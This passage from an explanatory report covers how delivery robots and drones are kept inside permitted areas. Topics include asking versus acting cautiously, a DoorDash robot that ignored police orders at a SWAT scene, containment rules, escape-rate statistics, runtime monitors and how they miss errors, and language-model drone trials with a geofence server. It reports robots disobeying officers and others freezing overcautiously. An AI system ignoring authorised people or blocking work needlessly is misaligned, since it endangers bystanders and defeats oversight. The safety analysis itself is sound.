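| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The last step more than doubles the number of questions but raises success by less than eight percentage points. Real results would probably be worse, because the simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake. The guarantee also didn't apply in buildings that weren't used for calibration, and a household robot would be in such a building from the day it arrives. In most tests in new buildings, the method fell short of its target for whole routes.

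A robot in doubt can also act more cautiously instead of asking. In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), a robot that is unsure of its forecast commits to fewer steps of its plan, or to none. Near an uncertain line, a robot could move half a meter and look again. This helps if the doubt is about position, but moving closer won't clarify what "the back room" means.

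### A delivery robot at a police operation

On June 15, 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot rolled into the scene. Officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around, according to Prada's *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026). It didn't leave even when they set off a flashbang, which KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reports exploded at the window of a home. Police eventually contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away in a truck. Prada writes that the robot did not directly interfere with the operation.

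In *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*, Moritz quotes DoorDash's statement to The Independent that the robot had "behaved as designed" by "stopping and waiting safely while authorities managed the scene." *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, which draws on a local television report, describes video of the robot continuing toward the perimeter after officers told it to turn around. Both accounts could be true if the robot kept going for a while before stopping. The robot's log would show when and why it stopped, but DoorDash's statement did not include those details.

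The people there could see that the street was closed, but the perimeter was new and may not have been on the robot's map. If it wasn't, conformal prediction might not have helped either. A robot that has never learned to recognize a police perimeter may confidently choose between two routes to the customer, and turning around may not be among its options.

Even if the robot stopped as designed, the design was poor for this situation, because a robot that waits inside a perimeter is in the way and at risk. It should have gone back the way it came, or at least called one of the remote operators that Moritz says DoorDash has for such problems. Moritz adds that the officers were probably entitled to disable the robot but may not have known how.

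The law was also unclear. A person who ignored such orders might face charges, but Arizona's obstruction statute covers someone who "knowingly" obstructs an investigation, and a robot has no criminal intent. The legislature didn't write the statute with delivery robots in mind. Moritz concludes that the robot would likely not face charges, but that the company could be civilly liable if its robot caused harm.

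### Tape, signs, gestures and voices

A person at the controls can misread a cordon too. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reached the yellow tape around a suspected shooting at Hollywood High School in Los Angeles. A cameraman lifted the tape, and the robot rolled through the scene past a group of police officers. The company told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that its robots are supposed to reroute at barrier tape, but the human supervisor believed someone was waving this one through. The supervisor understood the gesture correctly but wrongly assumed that the person making it had the authority to open the cordon.

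Signs designed for robots could make a limit easier to read. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) describes signs built from standard parts: a frame that shows the type of rule, a robot, an action, a target and an optional modifier. A prohibition frame with a gripper, a grasping symbol and an object means "do not grasp this object." A city could make a no-entry sign for delivery robots in the same way, and the modifier could mark an exception for authorized machines. But anyone could print a copy of such a sign, so a robot shouldn't rely on one for permission to enter.

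A spoken order raises the question of who is speaking. *Voice Agents* (2026) separates identity, which determines whose words count, from authorization, which limits what the machine may do in response. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) lists possible rules, such as obeying only a registered voice or acting on a safety command only after hearing it three times within five seconds. A registered voice works for the owner of a household robot, but a police officer in the street won't have registered. Requiring repetition helps rule out a misheard word but doesn't stop an impostor, who can also repeat the order.

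*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) warns against robots following directions from people they have not been assigned to follow, or acting on intentions inferred from a person's gaze or behavior. This is sensible when a stranger wants the robot to run a new errand. But the robot in Chandler would have stayed where it was if it had applied this rule to every order, because DoorDash had presumably not assigned it to follow those officers.

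The robot can resolve this by requiring different evidence for different orders. Let q be the chance that the speaker is a real officer. Suppose it costs 1,000 units to ignore a real officer's order to leave, and 10 to obey a false one. Obeying is the better choice when

1,000q > 10(1 − q), or q > 1 percent.

For an order to drive into a cordon, the penalties are reversed. Obeying an impostor carries a penalty of 1,000 and refusing a real officer carries a penalty of 10, so the robot should obey only if q, the probability that the officer is real, is above 99 percent.

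A uniform on camera, or even a firm shout, is therefore enough reason for the robot to turn back. Before accepting permission to come through, the robot needs stronger proof, such as a digitally signed message from the police or confirmation from a remote operator who has called the dispatcher. At Hollywood High, the robot should have stayed outside until someone had made that call. Pranksters could still send robots away, but the damage is limited if the robot withdraws to a safe spot, contacts its operator and resumes the delivery when the operator finds nothing wrong.

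### What caution costs

A robot that stays out whenever a limit is unclear may do very little. Fortune (2025) reports that a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles froze because it was "thoroughly confused" by a pet baby goat. Many unfamiliar things on a city sidewalk don't close the way ahead, and a robot that stops for all of them blocks people trying to get past.

Constant questions are also a burden, especially when they are hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that hard questions may bring wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. Their system works out which object a person wants by finding the visible feature, such as color or shape, that would narrow down the candidates most, then asking a short question about it. A household robot could similarly ask, "Do you mean the room with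 the desk?" The owner could answer that at once, but might have to think about "the northwest room."

The worst result of too many questions is a person who approves everything without looking. Suppose that, when entry is actually forbidden, the person wrongly approves it a fraction e of the time. With the costs used for the study door, asking now costs

2 + 100pe + 10p(1 − e),

because a wrong approval leads to a trespass and a correct refusal leads to a stop. This changes when a question is worthwhile:

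| Person who answers | Asking is the best choice when p is between |
|---|---|
| Never approves a forbidden entry | 2.2% and 80% |
| Approves half of them | 4.4% and 14.5% |
| Approves four out of five | never |

If a remote operator approves four out of five forbidden entries, the robot does better to decide by itself than to ask. Asking would also do harm because the log would show that a person had approved each trespass. A company can measure how often its operators approve forbidden entries by occasionally sending them a practice question with a known answer, when no robot is waiting to act on it.

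The robot can also ask less often. At breakfast, it can ask the owner which rooms are closed that day, replacing a series of interruptions with one question the owner has time to consider. It can remember that the hedge marks the edge of the yard, because that boundary rarely changes, but an answer about the study should expire that evening. Where a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, as at the edge of an open lawn, the robot can go ahead slowly and tell the owner afterward. It should save its questions for places like the study, where a wrong guess could expose something private.

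## How can anyone show in advance that the machine will stay inside?

A company that wants to deliver medicine by drone has to convince a regulator that the drone will stay in its operating area before it makes its first delivery. It can draw on several kinds of evidence, but each has gaps:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A rule holds in every case that the assumptions cover | Whether the rule and the assumptions are right |
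| Simulation | How the machine behaves in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to fly | Whether real wind, sensors and motors behave the same way |
| Fault injection, or breaking something on purpose | Whether the fallback works when a chosen part fails | Failures that nobody thought of |
| Field tests | That the real machine worked in the places and weather of the test | Rare failures and other places |
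| Operating records | How often machines left their area over many hours of real work | Anything before the first flight or after the next change |

The F-16 flights show why both proof and field tests are necessary. The theorem that Singletary and colleagues rely on covers every speed and heading in their model, which fourteen test scenarios could not do. But only the flights revealed that the real jet responded differently from the model and briefly exceeded its load limit.

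In a fault-injection test, Ramos Silva and Burke simulated a drone survey flight and, midway through, killed the program that had started it. Their server, which held the flight plan, completed 27 of the plan's 28 items. This is good evidence that the drone can survive the loss of that program, but it doesn't show what would happen if the server crashed.

### Four criteria for containment

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has its own version of SORA, the risk assessment that divides the space around a flight into volumes and buffers. The CAA's *COR* sets four containment criteria: the drone stays in its operational volume, its flight ends if it leaves that volume, the operator defines a suitable ground risk buffer, and the drone stays within that buffer.

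The rules set separate demands for integrity and assurance. According to the CAA's *Understanding the basics*, integrity is how well a requirement reduces a risk, and assurance is how certain one can be that it does. A parachute that opens 999 times out of 1,000 has high integrity, but if the only evidence is the seller's brochure, its assurance is low. Robustness combines the two and can be low, medium or high. The level an operator needs depends on the overall risk of the operation and on the risk to people in the adjacent area.

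| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the operational volume | Less than one exit per 1,000 flight hours, or no "probable" single failure that leads outside | Same as low | Less than one exit per 10,000 flight hours, or no "remote" single failure that leads outside |
| End the flight on exit | Start ending it immediately, and test the procedure | Also demonstrate the procedure in a dedicated flight test or a validated simulation | Same as medium |
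| Define the ground risk buffer | At least as wide as the operational volume is high, unless the operator can justify less | Also account for likely failures, weather, performance and how the drone behaves when containment activates | Same as medium |
| Stay within the buffer | No requirement | No single failure may lead outside, and critical software must meet an accepted standard | Same as medium |

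A probable failure is one the CAA expects at least once in a drone's life. A remote failure is unlikely in one drone's life but likely to happen several times across all drones of that type. At high robustness, the CAA also checks continuing compliance after it approves the operation.

Medium robustness adds protection for people farther away, for example through an independent system that ends the flight, but it doesn't require fewer exits from the operational volume than low robustness does. The added protection matters because a large fleet can have frequent exits even at the permitted rates. If 100 drones each fly five hours a day, the fleet flies 500 hours a day. At one exit per 1,000 hours, a drone would leave its operational volume every two days on average, and at one per 10,000 hours, every 20 days.

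Instead of demonstrating these rates in flight, operators can argue that no single failure of the relevant kind would take the drone outside. The CAA may accept a written explanation with diagrams as the design appraisal. Operators must also account for external events, such as lightning or radio interference, that could disable two systems the designer had counted as independent.

### How many hours without an escape are enough?

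In the drone trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, no aircraft left its zone in 110 trials in which a language model received an order to fly far outside it. If the true chance of an escape is p per trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)<sup>110</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/110</sup> = 2.7 percent.

So the trials rule out an escape rate above 2.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, but that bound applies to the models and the server together. The model declined the order in 48 trials, so only 62 trials tested the fence. Using 62 in the formula raises the upper bound to 4.7 percent.

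Both bounds assume that the trials were independent and resembled future use. But every trial used the same order, with the same distant target, and the software changed during the campaigns. The team fixed the fault in its altitude check on August 19, 2026, eight days after the first scored trial.

Regulators state their limits per flight hour. If escapes happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To support a rate below one escape in 10,000 hours with 95 percent confidence, a company needs

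T = −ln(0.05) × 10,000 ≈ 30,000 hours

without an escape. One drone flying day and night would take 3.4 years, while the fleet of 100 would take 60 days. If one escape happened along the way, the total would rise to about 47,000 hours.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate stays constant, and one escape doesn't make another more likely.
- The test flights have the same mix of wind, speeds, loads and places as the real deliveries.
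- Nobody changes the hardware or software in a way that affects containment.
- Someone notices every escape. If the records catch only half of them, the company needs 60,000 hours.
- The company chooses the number of hours beforehand and doesn't restart the count after a bad flight.

Even a drone ten times better than required might not pass. If its true rate is one escape in 100,000 hours, it still has a 26 percent chance of escaping at least once in the 30,000 hours.

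Testing alone becomes impractical for much rarer failures. In their hazard analysis of a neural network that flies an aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues warn that testing could take hundreds of billions of hours. The study they cite was about driverless cars and counted miles, not hours, but neither amount of testing is practical.

A company can do less testing if it tests two layers of protection separately. Suppose a drone leaves its operational volume less than once in 1,000 hours, and an independent cutoff fails to keep it within the buffer less than once in 100 exits. If those failures are unrelated, the drone leaves the buffer less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 300,000 hours without an escape. If the company tests each layer separately, it can be at least 90 percent confident that both limits hold after 3,000 hours without an exit and 299 successful cutoffs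 in a row.

Most projects attempt far fewer than 299 cutoffs in flight. NASA's Safeguard cut the power twice in its 48 test flights and worked both times. Those two successes alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78 percent. Bench tests can supply many more trials of the electronics, but they don't show where a falling drone lands.

The saving also disappears if both layers depend on the same position estimate. Suppose one exit in ten happens because of a satellite error that also disables the cutoff. The cutoff then fails in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9 percent of exits, and the drone leaves the buffer about once in 9,200 hours instead of once in 100,000. This is a strong reason to give the cutoff its own receiver, and preferably a different kind of sensor as well, because two satellite receivers can suffer the same interference.

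### From a fence rule to evidence

Since flight hours can't settle everything, a company also has to show that it designed the drone well. *DesCert* attempted this for a monitor that watches over a drone running ArduPilot. Its method links each requirement to the evidence that the software meets it:

1. The team described in ordinary language what the monitor should do after a fence breach, a low battery or a lost signal.
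2. They rewrote this in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyze. One rule tells the monitor to enter the state "Max Altitude Breach" if the drone breaks its height limit while no battery or satellite problem exists.
3. A tool called Text2Test searched the requirements for contradictions and gaps, then generated tests for them. For a battery threshold of 20 percent, it chose values such as 19.99 and 20.01.
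4. A model checker called Sally searched for any sequence of events that would violate a stated property.
5. Another tool, Radler, generated the code that runs the monitor every tenth of a second and carries its messages.
6. A database recorded which requirement, tool and test each result came from, so a reviewer could trace a claim back to its evidence.

Writing the requirements precisely exposed mistakes in the original plan. A drone with a low battery was to fly home, which requires a satellite fix, but the plan didn't cover a low battery and a lost fix together, so the team added a rule to land immediately. The plan also gave the three kinds of fence breach equal priority, so a drone that broke two limits at once could have responded unpredictably. The team put the height limit first, then the polygon, then the range.

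*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) argues that failures often come from incomplete or contradictory requirements rather than coding errors. Tests based on a faulty requirement will not reveal the fault, because software that meets the requirement will pass.

The chain of evidence also had gaps. The reported model checks covered the battery, satellite, radio and normal-operation rules, but not the breach rules, and they tested fairly weak properties. For example, the battery check showed that the monitor leaves its "normal" state when the charge is low, but not that the drone lands safely. The team tried its code-analysis tools only on isolated examples, so it did not systematically connect the requirements to the finished source code.

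Even a formal requirement can contain a simple error. The distance formula printed in *DesCert* subtracts the squares of the coordinates, when it should square their differences. For two points at the same height, (30, 40) and (50, 0), it gives a distance of zero, although they are about 45 meters apart. One requirement uses distance to decide whether the drone has arrived at its rally point. The mistake may exist only in the document, but if the software uses the same formula, it could be proved to meet the requirement and still misjudge whether the drone has arrived.

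### When two safeguards interfere

Software can also fail when every part works as its designer intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they then ask what would happen if it was never sent, was sent in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough.

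Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to their proposed flight test of a neural network. Besides the geofence and collision filter and the safety pilot, the aircraft would have an envelope monitor, which would hand control to the pilot if a quantity such as speed or angle of attack exceeded a limit. The analysis found several ways for these three safeguards to work against one another:

- **Different ranges.** The envelope monitor might allow an angle of attack that the geofence filter was not designed for. The filter could then issue an unsafe command while the envelope monitor detected nothing wrong. The filter therefore has to work across the monitor's entire range.
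- **A rescue that trips another limit.** The filter might avoid the fence with a maneuver that exceeds the envelope monitor's limits, which would disconnect the filter in the middle of its rescue.
- **Noise near a limit.** A noisy reading could make the envelope monitor switch to the pilot when the aircraft was still within its limits.
- **Restarting outside the fence.** If someone turned the filter off and the aircraft crossed the fence, the filter might have no safe command to give when it came back on. The interface should warn the crew before they restart it.
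- **Mismatched units.** One part might send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. A command for 169 feet per second, or 100 knots, would then become a command for 169 knots.
- **Clocks that disagree.** A correct command could arrive too late if the filter and the component that receives it were out of step.

The team also considered changes to the fence during a flight. The safety pilot should be flying when the crew makes one, and software should first check that the aircraft is far enough from the new fence to avoid crossing it.

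A delivery drone could have a similar conflict. Suppose its filter brakes at the fence by tilting the drone 45 degrees, but the autopilot levels the drone whenever it tilts more than 30 degrees. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they stop the drone from braking at the fence, and testing either rule alone would not reveal the problem.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and analysts can overlook some. Engineers mainly use it to decide what to design for and which faults to inject. Many of the study's remedies rely on the safety pilot, so a drone company would need different ones.

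### Refusing a command is not a recovery

ASTM International, a standards organization, has a standard for runtime assurance called F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind its second edition, which they helped write. The standard calls the software that engineers can't fully verify the "complex function." Four simpler components keep it within bounds:

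- An input manager checks data for errors and inconsistencies before the other components use it.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behavior or both.
- A switch disconnects the complex function when the monitor detects a problem.
- A recovery function takes over and keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

These components need as much assurance as the complex function would have needed for the same job. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a safety assessment determines how much they need. If a failure could be catastrophic, a quickly written monitor isn't good enough, however simple it is.

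The standard also requires that, wherever the complex function operates, a monitor can detect its errors and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's only recovery is to hover, and it can hold its position only in winds of up to 10 m/s, the company must either add another recovery for stronger winds or forbid flights in them. A person may serve as the recovery function, but the company must allow for that person's reaction time.

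Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their server differs from this standard in two ways. They did not develop it to an assurance level set by a formal safety assessment, and it mostly just refuses commands. It therefore can't stop a drone drifting toward the fence in the wind, whereas a recovery function would make the drone brake, turn back or land.

The server also doesn't alert a person. The team compares the server with draft European guidance for highly automated aircraft, which describes an independent system that can restrain or override the AI and that alerts the operator. To meet F3269, a company could keep the server's checks and add a separately assured monitor on the drone, with authority to start a recovery by itself.

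### What a clean test record can miss

A drone can pass every fence test even if its map is wrong. If the stored boundary is three meters beyond the real one, the drone will stop at the stored line each time and the log will show no breach. *DesCert* assumed that the fence was correct. Hobbs and colleagues' overview of runtime assurance lists accurate terrain data among the requirements for Auto GCAS, the system that keeps jets from hitting the ground. A drone company should likewise have someone measure a sample of its boundaries on the ground, without using the drone's map.

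Position errors can go unnoticed in the same way. If the drone wrongly reports that it is inside the fence, an evaluator who checks only the drone's own log will miss the error. The monitor in *DesCert* was vulnerable to this because it received breach reports from the autopilot it was supposed to watch. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked real drones to move one meter, they measured the distance with the autopilot's own estimate. Its error was about as large as the move, so they concluded only that the drones had moved in the right direction. A fence test over a narrow yard needs an independent position measurement, such as one from surveyed cameras.

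Software updates can make past flight hours less relevant. The fleet that flies 500 hours a day accumulates 15,000 hours a month. If the company changes its containment software every month, it never reaches 30,000 hours on one version. A separate monitor helps with this problem. ASTM intends its standard to allow upgrades to the complex function with few changes to the aircraft's approval. The monitor's record remains useful after such an upgrade, but it doesn't guarantee containment, because a new controller might approach the fence faster or from directions the old one never did.

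Test sites are often easier than the places where machines will work. Ramos Silva and Burke flew their real drones in netted cages, no higher than three meters and no faster than 2 m/s, and they make no claim about flights in the open. At the same deceleration, a drone flying at 15 m/s needs 56 times the braking distance of one flying at 2 m/s. Tall buildings can also block satellite signals that are clear over a field. Testing should therefore include the worst places on the planned routes, with the heaviest permitted parcel and the strongest permitted tailwind.

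### Watching the fleet after approval

Once deliveries begin, the company can check whether its predictions were right. Escapes should be too rare to give an early warning, so it also needs to count the times a monitor had to intervene. The requirements for Auto GCAS include recording data about every activation. For a drone, the record should include its speed, its distance from the fence, the wind, and the versions of its software and map.

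Suppose the fleet's monitors normally intervene four times per 1,000 hours, and after an update they intervene 12 times in the next 1,000 hours, which the fleet flies in two days. Chance alone would produce 12 or more interventions in only about one in 1,000 such periods, so the company should investigate at once. If the update had also raised the escape rate from one to three per 10,000 hours, there would still be a 74 percent chance of no escape in those two days, so a company that counted only escapes would probably not notice the change.

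The company should also investigate a sudden drop in interventions, because the monitor may have stopped working. Before each takeoff, the company could feed the monitor a simulated position outside the fence and check that it orders a recovery. It could also compare a sample of real flights with tracks from ground cameras or radar, to find escapes that the drones didn't record.

New services can start where an escape would do the least harm, such as over farmland, and expand as their operating records grow. But hours flown over farmland are weak evidence that a drone will stay inside its area among tall buildings, so each new kind of place needs its own tests and a cautious start.

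The company should also decide before launch what will make it suspend flights. If a gust carries one drone out of its area on an unusually windy street, closing that street to drones may be enough while engineers investigate. If the cause is a fault in the monitor, the company should ground every drone that runs the same version of it.
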